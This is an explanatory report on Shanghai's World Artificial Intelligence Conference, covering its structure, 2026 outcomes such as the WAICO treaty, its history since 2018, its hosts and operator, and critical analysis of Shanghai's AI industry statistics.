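# The World Artificial Intelligence Conference and China's AI Diplomacy

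## What is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference?

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a yearly event in Shanghai that combines a technology fair, a large programme of talks and a diplomatic meeting on how countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI). It began in 2018, and Chinese central ministries host it jointly with the city government. Since 2024, its full English name has been the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The ninth edition ran from 17 to 20 July 2026.

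News from WAIC in Shanghai can be about a speech by China's president, a government plan, a university-organized panel in a hotel, or a dancing robot on a company's stand. All of these appear under the conference's name, but only some carry the authority of the Chinese state, so readers need to know which ones do.

### The parts of the event

The opening ceremony carries the most authority. In 2026 it took place on 17 July at the Grand Halls. Xi Jinping gave the keynote, his first at the conference. The official account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), also lists speeches by the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Chen Jining, who heads the Communist Party in Shanghai, presided.

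A Chinese leader's speech at the conference is state policy, although the public may see only part of it. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 edition, and staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, were in the audience. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that the government had released only a summary of Li's remarks, and that the full speech went deeper on some points. By contrast, the party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed Xi's speech the next day.

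The High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance is the diplomatic part of the conference, where participants represent governments or international organisations. The 2026 session, on 18 July, drew representatives of around 80 countries and organisations, and an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, spoke for China, as the ministry reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). Concordia AI describes the 2025 equivalent as a ministerial meeting attended by over 30 other countries and organisations.

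The main forum follows the opening ceremony. Concordia AI describes it as effectively an extension of the ceremony, backed by several ministries, but many of its speakers hold no government office. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, gave a keynote there, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, talked on stage with Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive. The hosts invite people they want the audience to hear, but those speakers' opinions are not necessarily Chinese policy.

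The plenaries are harder to classify. The 2025 conference had two, one on the frontiers of science and one on development and safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the safety plenary. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A vice mayor of Shanghai opened the three-hour session, followed by an official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, and then by academics and think-tank heads. The NDRC official said the member institutions had set up CnAISDA with the government's support, so the association falls somewhere between a public body and a scholarly one.

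The conference also includes about 150 smaller forums, and readers can learn most of what they need to know about each from its list of organisers. For a forum on 18 July 2026, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026) lists the institute as an organiser alongside an AI governance association and a United Nations University project. Huawei was a co-organiser, the China offices of the UN Development Programme and UNICEF were among the supporters, and the office of the conference's organising committee was the "guiding organization". The forum was therefore part of the official programme, but its speakers represented only themselves or their employers. Officials also attend such forums, and a vice minister speaks for the ministry even when another organisation is the host. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at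 WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a vice minister of industry and a UN under-secretary-general attended a forum on technical standards hosted by a Chinese standards institute, in which European standards bodies also took part.

In 2026 the programme also included a research conference, WAIC Academic, chaired by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Like most scientific conferences, it selected papers from submissions, accepting 57 of 282 according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026).

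Most visitors come for the exhibition, a trade fair where companies use robots, chips and free gifts to attract attention. Nobody on the exhibition floor speaks for the government, even if the government owns part of their company. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described her visit in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. The hall was packed and sweltering, and some stands gave cold water to anyone who would follow the company on WeChat. The officials and academics spoke in a separate building across the street, with a shopping mall in between.

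Closed workshops also take place around the conference, mostly out of public view. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, describes one held on the evening of 18 July. CnAISDA organised it, and more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, India and South Korea and science officials from foreign embassies. Such workshops let officials and researchers talk without committing anyone. Some follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Scientists also hold their own meetings around the same time. In July 2025, Chinese and Western researchers met in Shanghai just before the conference and signed a "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety. It is unrelated to the similarly named Shanghai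 Declaration, which the conference issued in 2024.

### The size of the 2026 edition

The 2026 conference had 158 forums, and 1,117 companies showed 4,486 exhibits across more than 100,000 square metres, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's closing summary, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), also lists 1,568 invited experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers, and official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations.

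These figures all come from the organisers. The city co-hosts the event, and China Daily is a state newspaper. Reports in other outlets don't independently confirm the figures. Caixin Global's *At WAIC, China's AI Boom Runs Into Commercial Reality* (2026) gives the same exhibition totals, and NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) attributes its numbers to state media. Lower figures also circulate because articles published before the opening relied on forecasts. Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), published three days ahead, forecast more than 140 forums and 1,400 guests.

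The event was almost certainly very large, but its attendance is less clear. China Daily reports over 400,000 on-site visitors, while Caixin Global reports over 400,000 visits. A person who came on all four days would count as one visitor but four visits. The figure of 102 includes both countries and organisations, so it does not show how many countries sent someone.

### Declarations, statements, plans and treaties

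The conference has produced four kinds of document, which differ considerably in who backs them and in the consequences of ignoring them. News reports tend to treat them alike.

A declaration sets out principles or intentions but creates no legal duties. Its political weight depends on who has adopted it, so a declaration that fifty governments negotiated and endorsed carries more weight than one that a host reads out. An example is the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance of 4 July 2024, which Chen Jining announced at the opening ceremony (Concordia AI, 2024). *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) refers to the declaration's "signatories" but names none.

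A chair's statement is the host's own summary of a meeting, which participants need not sign or adopt. Diplomats often use one when they cannot agree on a joint text or do not think one is worth the effort. The 2026 conference issued one with fifteen numbered points. The full text, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), describes what "the Conference" notes, recognises and calls for, and does not list any governments that agreed. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) dates the statement to 17 July, the day before the High-Level Meeting, so it cannot be a record of what delegations said there, though they may have seen drafts in advance.

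An action plan lists measures, and it matters which body issues it. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 has 13 proposals, including shared platforms for safety testing. Concordia AI noted that it was released in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that it named no agency to carry it out. The NDRC and other government departments issued the plan that followed on 17 July 2026, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. An official plan of this sort sets priorities for Chinese agencies but does not bind other countries.

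On 16 July 2026, the day before the conference, 29 founding countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Other countries have signed since, including Brunei, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Only a treaty legally binds states, and it binds only those that join. Signing is often a first step, and the obligations then take effect only after the country ratifies the treaty.

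### Words that need explaining

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish the two, using "safety" for harm that systems cause by accident or through unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers or protection of the state. Official Chinese texts can leave the meaning open, so the translator has to choose. In the speech printed by People's Daily, Xi asks how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. The Foreign Ministry's English version uses "security" there but "safety and security" elsewhere. Someone who reads only the English therefore can't infer much from either word.

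In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), the analyst Paul Triolo writes that *anquan* in China's AI debate has more often meant public safety and social stability, with less attention to loss of control, the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. He thinks this is starting to change. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the DigiChina collection that "controllable", another common term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

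The "AI divide" is the gap between countries that can build and use AI and those that cannot. In its first report, in July 2026, a UN scientific panel broadened the term to include unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as unequal access to it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

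The usual remedy in Chinese and UN texts is capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries with training, infrastructure and institutions so that they can build and use AI themselves. Both kinds of text call these countries the Global South, a term for developing countries as a group. China's offers in 2026 included 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, and an AI-powered weather-warning system for 30 countries.

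Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Purists object to calling such models "open source" because the developer may still keep the training data and methods secret, but Chinese official documents generally use that term.

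Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad. At WAIC, the term mostly refers to American limits on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, which restrict what Chinese developers can buy. China also has its own AI export controls, and Concordia AI examined the latest ones in an October 2026 issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

Two diplomatic projects from 2023 form the background to the conference's governance side. The first is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi put forward in October of that year. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and for international rules to take shape under the United Nations. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), the ministry's coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, mentioned WAIC together with the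 initiative at a press briefing in July 2026 and described the conference as the basis for a platform for international exchange. The second project is the AI summit series, intergovernmental meetings that the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and that continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. CnAISDA made its public debut at the Paris summit in February 2025, five months before it ran a plenary in Shanghai.

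## How did a technology fair become a diplomatic event?

The conference began as a technology fair and took on most of its diplomatic role in 2024. The exhibition covered 5,000 square metres in 2018. It had grown to 40,000 by 2021, according to the organisers' review, World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021), and it passed 100,000 in 2026. Through the first six editions, Shanghai mainly used the event to promote itself as a place to build and buy AI. From the start, scholars, lawyers and executives at the event discussed how to govern AI and issued texts about it, but the central government did not put its weight behind that part of the programme until 2024.

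| Year | Theme | Most senior Chinese official at the opening | Main governance output | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AI Empowering a New Era | Liu He, vice premier | Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development | First edition |
| 2019 | Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Possibilities | Li Qiang, Shanghai party secretary | AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines | Musk and Ma debate |
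| 2020 | Intelligent Connectivity, Indivisible Community | Li Qiang, Shanghai party secretary | Executives' calls for cooperation between countries | Mostly online |
| 2021 | Intelligent Connectivity, Inspirational Cities | Li Qiang, Shanghai party secretary | White paper on trustworthy AI | Large exhibition, with the online platform kept |
| 2022 | Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse | Li Qiang, Shanghai party secretary | None among the results announced at the opening | Focus on the metaverse |
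| 2023 | Intelligent Connectivity Generating Future | Chen Jining, Shanghai party secretary | A university's ethical guidelines for large models | Focus on large language models |
| 2024 | Governing AI for Good and for All | Li Qiang, premier | Shanghai Declaration | High-Level Meeting and new name |
| 2025 | Global Solidarity in the AI Era | Li Qiang, premier | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Proposal for an international organisation |
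| 2026 | AI Partnership for a Brighter Future | Xi Jinping, president | Chair's statement, and the WAICO treaty the day before | Xi and foreign leaders on stage |

### The first six editions

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017, fourteen months before the conference first opened. The plan called for China to keep pace with AI development abroad and make the technology an important new source of growth by 2020. By 2025, China was to achieve major breakthroughs and make AI integral to the economy, and by 2030 it was to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. Thome, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees the conference as a direct result of this early commitment to AI. She also points out that the plan treated standards and regulation as part of becoming an AI power, so governance was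 on the national agenda before the conference existed.

The first edition opened on 17 September 2018 with strong backing from Beijing. According to USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence* (2018), the NDRC, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and two national academies hosted it with the city. Vice Premier Liu He gave a keynote. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He Wei, 2018) reported that Li Qiang, then Shanghai's party secretary, read out a congratulatory letter from Xi Jinping.

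The next day, experts at a forum on AI safety issued the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development. They called for privacy protection, clear rules on who is responsible when AI causes harm, and efforts to stop military abuse of AI from threatening peace. He Wei (2018) reports in *Security paramount in AI field* that they also wanted risk assessment and oversight of "self-improvement and self-replication of machines". They raised this concern early. Seven years later, Concordia AI still thought it notable when Zheng Nanning, a senior Chinese engineer who had briefed the party's Politburo, warned at the main forum that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

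Most of the worries in 2018 were more immediate. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2018) covered the forum at length, focusing on data leaks, opaque algorithms, liability for accidents and lost jobs. It also warned that any country that slowed its AI research would run a serious risk in international competition. The initiative's drafters admitted that they did not yet know how to deal with some of the dangers they had identified. On 19 September, a seminar of about 250 people from law, business and public institutions released a second Shanghai initiative, on AI and the future rule of law.

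The 2019 conference produced a longer text, the AI Security and Rule of Law Guidelines. The organisers released it on 30 August, apparently only in Chinese and without named authors, and a party-run news site carried it as an image file inside an article, which helps explain why few foreigners noticed it. The English version, World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2019), is a translation that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology commissioned the following year. The guidelines cover algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and legal liability. The section on algorithms warns that developers increasingly cannot explain their own systems' decisions, and that this will lead to "a loss of control over technology". On liability, the guidelines treat AI products as tools and place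 legal responsibility on the people who design, make, operate and use them. The proposed remedies, which include testing important applications, tightening data law and retraining displaced workers, are for lawmakers, regulators and companies within China, so the text gave foreign ministries nothing to negotiate.

The conference's best-known moment came at the same edition, on 29 August 2019, when Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, debated on stage as part of the opening events. Ma argued that AI posed no threat to humanity, and Musk replied "famous last words", according to The News International's *Jack Ma vs Elon Musk*. The two also talked about Mars, death and jobs. They avoided the trade war between the United States and China, and some in the audience found the conversation disappointing, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *Tesla's Musk,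 Alibaba's Ma talk aliens and AI, skip issues like trade* (2019).

NDTV judged that Musk's presence at the debate lent credibility to China's ambition to lead in AI by 2030, just as Donald Trump was trying to hold the country back. But the debate was between two businessmen. The foreign officials at that year's "International Day" were a vice mayor of Milan and a department head in Seoul's city government, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Opening Ceremony of World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2019* (2019). The conference was much further along as a business event. Zhu (2019), in *WAIC*, reported that companies were due to sign more than 70 AI and 5G projects, and that ten firms joined the four already on a national AI platform at the opening session.

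The pandemic moved most of the 2020 edition online, and the organisers called it a "cloud summit". Speakers appeared live, on video and as holograms. The heads of two UN agencies, the Industrial Development Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, sent video speeches, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020* (2020). China Daily's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025) reports more than 250 million online views. That audience made the conference much more visible, but views are a poor measure of diplomatic interest.

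Executives did much of the talking about governance that year. Yin Qi, who ran the facial recognition company Megvii, said his firm had no industry standards or laws to follow when it took the technology into finance five years earlier. He wanted national rules for data ownership and exchange. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the American investment firm Blackstone, said countries needed to cooperate on AI's ethical problems, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020).

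In 2021 the organisers listed several governance texts among the conference's results, including what they called China's first white paper on trustworthy AI, a blue book on AI and the rule of law, and a model agreement for open data. By their own figures, the governance forum drew about 1.5 million online views, far fewer than the plenary on industry (about 7.6 million) or the opening ceremony (about 73 million). Li Qiang's speech that year was about digitising cities, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today* (2021).

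Governance almost disappeared from the opening in 2022. The theme was the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. The results announced on stage were 100 typical uses of AI, an industry award and a list of metaverse projects, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Intelligent connectivity, infinite multiverse* (2022). "Security governance" was still a topic at the smaller forums.

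By July 2023, ChatGPT had shifted the conference's focus to large language models. Liu (2023) reported in *Over 30 LLMs Go on Show at WAIC 2023* that companies showed more than 30 models, with a special area for the major developers. Tongji University in Shanghai released ethical guidelines and a risk assessment for ChatGPT-style models, and published a white paper with the technology company Baidu on legal responsibility for self-driving cars, according to Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023). This was serious work, but it was released at a district-level forum away from the main stage. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's list of hosts includes the planning, industry and science authorities, the internet regulator and national scientific bodies, but not the Foreign Ministry.

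### What was new in 2024

The seventh edition opened on 4 July 2024 under the longer name the conference still uses. The added High-Level Meeting gave foreign governments their own session. Li Qiang returned, this time as premier, and *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that he reminded the audience of Xi's letter to the first edition. China Daily reported that delegations came from G20 and BRICS countries. The 2023 conference had held two plenaries, on technology and industry. Concordia AI lists three main forums for 2024, including one titled "Global AI Governance".

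The organisers also changed the theme to "Governing AI for Good and for All". Every year from 2019 to 2023, it had begun with "Intelligent Connectivity". Wenhui Bao (2024) used a Chinese word for a council chamber to describe the high-level forum the hosts wanted, where governments, companies and researchers would deliberate on the rules for AI.

*Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI* (Zhu, 2024) described the Shanghai Declaration as "representing China's stance" on AI. None of the earlier initiatives and guidelines had that standing. A forum of experts could call for oversight of self-replicating machines in 2018 without committing the Chinese government to anything, and foreign diplomats had little reason to read the result. They had more reason to read the declaration, which Shanghai's party secretary announced after a speech by the premier.

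Two common statements about the 2024 conference need correcting. The texts from 2018 and 2019 make it hard to accept the state broadcaster CGTN's (2024) claim that this was the first time the conference had emphasised AI safety and governance. It was, however, the first time governance had supplied the theme and half the event's name. Concordia AI wrote that no such high-ranking official had attended before 2024. This is correct in that no premier, China's second-ranked official, had attended, but readers could take it to mean that the central leadership had stayed away. Liu He had spoken in 2018 as a vice premier and Politburo member. At the next five editions, the senior politician at the opening was Shanghai's party secretary, who also sat on the Politburo but attended as the host.

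### What 2025 and 2026 added

The 2025 edition kept the new format, and Li Qiang came again, this time to propose an international AI organisation. The conference also released its 13-point action plan. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the ministerial meeting that other countries were welcome to help design the organisation. Safety got its own plenary, but the number of forums on safety and governance barely rose, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, by Concordia AI's count.

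The rank of the speakers rose again in 2026, when Xi spoke in person, eight years after sending his letter. The WAICO treaty, which now accompanied the conference, matters more in the long run. Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among WAICO's founders. An organisation with members and a headquarters is harder to drop than the documents from each previous conference, which could be ignored at the next one.

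### Why it changed when it did

Thome's explanation, that the event followed domestic AI policy, works best for the years before 2024. It accounts for the founding date, the ministries among the hosts, and themes such as digital cities and the metaverse, which matched the enthusiasms of planners and industry. It also fits the 2019 guidelines, which came two months after a national expert group published principles for responsible AI (translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2019). The 2018 safety initiative fits less well because it came nine months before those principles.

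Tianjin's World Intelligence Congress, which began in 2017, a year before Shanghai's event, is a bigger problem for this account. The Congress lists among the hosts of its May 2018 edition every central body that would host the Shanghai conference four months later, plus the national science association. National policy thus produced two AI conferences with nearly the same national hosts, so something else has to explain why Shanghai's got the High-Level Meeting. Thome widens her account to include the global governance initiatives that Beijing announced from 2022, but those are foreign policy. Once they count as causes, the account is no longer about domestic policy, and the question becomes why China's foreign policy on AI changed.

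A second explanation is that China was responding to the Bletchley summit and feared that others would write the rules without it. This fits the timing of the 2024 conference. The July 2023 conference was still an industry event, the summit followed in November, and the next conference in Shanghai included a diplomatic meeting and a declaration. But Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came before the summit. The Cyberspace Administration of China was circulating the text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), by 19 October, about two weeks before Bletchley. The initiative could therefore have been a response to the plans for a summit, which the British government had announced in June, but not to what happened there.

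The fear of exclusion has better support, since it shows in the initiative's wording. The copy on the Chinese site Secrss gives every country an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. A government confident of its place in the rule-making would have less need to mention social systems. Still, China had attended the Bletchley summit and joined its declaration. In May 2024 it also issued a joint declaration on AI with France and held its first intergovernmental talks on AI with the United States, as Huanqiu notes. By the summer Beijing was pursuing AI diplomacy through several channels, and a yearly meeting in China was a useful addition. This is the best explanation of the 2024 format, although the evidence for it is timing and wording, and Bletchley was probably only one of the prompts. It does not explain why experts in Shanghai were issuing safety texts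 in 2018.

The third explanation, that the event grew with the strength of Chinese models, does not fit the order of events in 2024. 21jingji's *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai, spotlighting homegrown AIGC* (2023) described rapid growth but acknowledged that Chinese models still trailed foreign ones. Huanqiu cites a Chinese government-affiliated institute's 2024 estimate that 36 per cent of the world's 1,328 large models were Chinese, second to the United States, but that count does not measure quality. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that changed many foreigners' minds, came out in January 2025, six months after the High-Level Meeting, the new name and the premier's first visit.

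The strength of China's models is a more persuasive explanation for what came afterwards. Thome quotes Eric Schmidt, who said in 2025 that China had not seemed to grasp AI's potential when he visited in 2023, and that its models had since made "tremendous progress". An offer to share AI with poorer countries is more attractive when the technology is good, which may help to explain why China felt able to propose an organisation in July 2025 and found governments willing to join. Kimi K3, the powerful model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, came too late to have influenced the WAICO signing that day or Xi's speech the next day.

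None of the three explains well why the diplomatic meeting went to Shanghai. Li Qiang's career may be part of the answer. He read out Xi's letter in 2018, attended the next four openings as the city's party secretary, and became premier in March 2023. When Beijing wanted a venue for its AI diplomacy, its head of government already knew the conference well. This is an inference from his career, and it cannot explain the timing by itself, because he was already premier in July 2023 and did not attend.

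## Who runs the conference, and what does Shanghai gain from it?

Central ministries give WAIC its official standing, but Shanghai does most of the organising, through its economic commission and a state-owned events company. The city openly uses the conference to recruit AI companies and the researchers and investors they need. It is hard to tell how much of the local industry's growth would have happened without the conference.

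### The hosts

The State Council approved the first conference, according to TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018). Its seven hosts were the city government and six central bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. By 2021 the China Association for Science and Technology, an umbrella body for scientific societies, had joined them, as Invest in China's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021) shows. The same eight hosted the 2023 edition, according to Shanghai Maritime University's introduction to the event, *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍*.

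The Foreign Ministry and the Education Ministry became hosts in 2024, and the Academy of Engineering dropped out, according to the host list in the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024). The Foreign Ministry comes first on that list, which means little because the Chinese government usually names its ministries in that order. The commission that supervises the central government's companies became the tenth host in 2025, and Xinhua also counted ten hosts for 2026.

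The NDRC has kept a large role in the conference, although the Foreign Ministry has added a diplomatic side to it. Zhou Haibing, one of the NDRC's deputy heads, announced the 2026 edition at a press conference in June, Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026) reported. At the event, the NDRC released the new action plan and a collection of AI success stories from more than 20 countries, according to Tanner and colleagues.

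Within the city government, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, which is in charge of industry, runs the conference. Four months before the first edition, the commission's *Division of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2018) listed organising WAIC among the division's duties, alongside drafting AI policy and promoting major projects, so the same officials plan the industry and run its main showcase.

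### The company that operates it

Donghao Lansheng Exhibition Group, which trades on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, operates the conference. Its city-owned parent holds about 63 per cent of the shares, directly and through a subsidiary. The company's annual report summary (兰生股份, 2026) lists WAIC alongside the Shanghai Marathon, an industrial fair and a pet show. WAIC had 355,000 visits in 2025, more than any other event on the list, though the pet show took up more floor space. The company counts visits rather than people, so the figure of 400,000 for 2026 probably does too.

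The company earns money from stands, tickets, advertising, sponsorship and commissions charged to event hosts. It also runs and rents out space in the World Expo exhibition hall, one of WAIC's main venues. Its net profit from all its business in 2025 was about 326 million yuan. Under the dividend planned for that year, its city-owned shareholders would receive roughly 139 million yuan. That is a small sum for a city government, so profit can hardly be Shanghai's main reason for holding the event.

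The company wants to turn WAIC into a bigger business. On 25 July 2024, three weeks after the first WAIC to include a High-Level Meeting, its board approved a subsidiary for the conference with 50 million yuan in capital. According to the company's stock exchange filing, the subsidiary will build AI services around the conference, including digital events and exhibitions abroad. Its name, Weike Yinli, appears to combine a Chinese rendering of "WAIC" with the word for gravity. In November 2025 the company took an event called AI Gravity to Singapore, where it drew 3,500 visits.

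### The city's plans

In 2017, before WAIC existed, Shanghai and its riverside district of Xuhui, where the first WAIC took place, organised a Global (Shanghai) AI Innovation Summit. A later Xuhui plan, published by the Shanghai Municipal Government, describes such events as an "amplifier" for the investment environment and a "gravity field" for high-quality resources. By then Xuhui had about a fifth of the city's thousand or so core AI companies.

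Shanghai's first AI strategy was a set of "implementation opinions", the usual name for a document that turns national policy into local measures. The city government dated it October 2017 and published it in November. China Daily's *Shanghai positions itself as nation's AI hub* (2017) counted 21 measures and reported that the main targets for 2020 were an AI industry worth more than 100 billion yuan, ten leading companies and six areas where visitors could see AI in use. The city later reported that the industry was already worth 134 billion yuan in 2018, so either the target was very modest or the later count was broader.

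The action plan for 2019–2021 gave the conference a formal role in this strategy. Thome notes that the plan named WAIC as one of several "hub-type innovation platforms" that would gather resources from around the world. The city unveiled the plan at the conference's closing ceremony on 31 August 2019 and offered to pay 30 per cent of the investment in key AI projects, up to 20 million yuan each. It also set up an AI investment fund that day with a target of 10 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019).

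The closing ceremony is still the city's part of the event, while national leaders and foreign guests dominate the opening. In 2025 the city used it to launch a fund for corporate venture capital with an initial 3 billion yuan, City News Service reported. The 2026 ceremony included the signing of 32 AI projects in Shanghai, worth more than 40.9 billion yuan. The organisers also announced 20.36 billion yuan in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before, and 177 major procurement delegations, according to China Daily.

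These sums may overstate the conference's effect, because intended purchases are not yet sales and companies may have decided on some of the investments long before the ceremony. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator, announced more than 25 billion yuan for computing infrastructure in Shanghai at the 2026 conference, but a national operator would probably have built much of this anyway.

By 2025 Shanghai had plans for most branches of the AI industry. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality lists that year's documents, which cover AI applications, cloud computing, open-source software, manufacturing and "embodied intelligence" (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). The city also gives companies 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers for computing power, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), a reprint from the state magazine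 Outlook Weekly. It has promised another 1 billion yuan a year for 2026–2030 to help AI companies grow, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds* (2026).

### How big is Shanghai's AI industry?

At a press conference ten days before the 2026 edition, vice-mayor Chen Jie said that Shanghai had 394 major AI enterprises and that their "combined industry scale" in 2025 exceeded 637 billion yuan, up 39.5 per cent. A major enterprise is one with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai set to host record world AI event* (2026). The statistics come from the city's economic commission, which helps to organise WAIC and has good reason to want large numbers.

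The total should be treated with caution. In January 2026 the commission estimated the industry at just over 550 billion yuan for 2025, with growth of more than 30 per cent, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). That early estimate may have been too low, but the 2024 baseline also seems to have changed. Growth of 39.5 per cent to 637 billion yuan implies about 457 billion for 2024, and 550 billion would be only 20 per cent above that, not more than 30 per cent.

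The number of companies is also odd, because it did not change. City News Service gives 394 for the end of March 2025, and China Daily's *Shanghai rising as leader in AI integration* (2026) gives 394 for the first nine months. A fast-growing industry should have had more companies above the threshold by then, so the commission is probably following a fixed list. The city's AI plan for 2021–2025 counts 1,149 "key" AI companies at the end of 2020, evidently by a looser definition.

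Shanghai's total looks most doubtful when compared with the national one. A research institute under the industry ministry put China's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Shanghai would account for about half of that, yet the city claims only about a third of China's AI professionals and nearly a tenth of its computing supply. The two totals probably measure different things, and Shanghai's may include substantial revenue from products other than AI.

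The city's figures are more credible on the industry's growth than on its size. By the city's count, the industry grew from 134 billion yuan in 2018 to more than 380 billion in 2023, and the number of major companies rose from 183 to 348. WAIC ran throughout these years, but it did not necessarily cause the growth. The institute estimated national growth in 2025 at 40 per cent, almost the same as Shanghai's, so there is no sign that hosting the conference gave the city an advantage that year. Chen Jie himself said that the conference had grown because the city's AI industry was thriving.

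Xinhua reports a national AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan based in Shanghai and another AI fund of 22.5 billion yuan. The first is national money, so Shanghai gains from hosting the fund but cannot count on all of it going to local companies. The second is probably the municipal "parent fund", which invests through smaller funds. In both cases, companies may have received much less than the headline figure. The city's 2019 AI fund, which had a target of 10 billion yuan, seems to be the one that had raised 3.1 billion by June 2024. According to city officials, it had invested in 12 smaller funds, including ones run by the investment firms Sequoia Capital and MiraclePlus, and had helped mobilise a total of 57.2 billion yuan in investment.

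### The laboratory and the Fudan centre

Two local institutions that supply the conference with content also began there. The first is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large public research institute launched at the 2020 edition. City officials name it alongside companies such as MiniMax and SenseTime as a leading developer of AI models, and the 2024 conference included a contest built around its InternLM model. Much of its recent work is on AI for science, though it also does safety research. Its database of scientific literature has processed more than 25 million papers, and it worked with a university and an energy company to build an AI system that helps develop materials for storing electricity. The city uses the laboratory to offer outside researchers computing power, data and models, which makes Shanghai a more attractive place to work.

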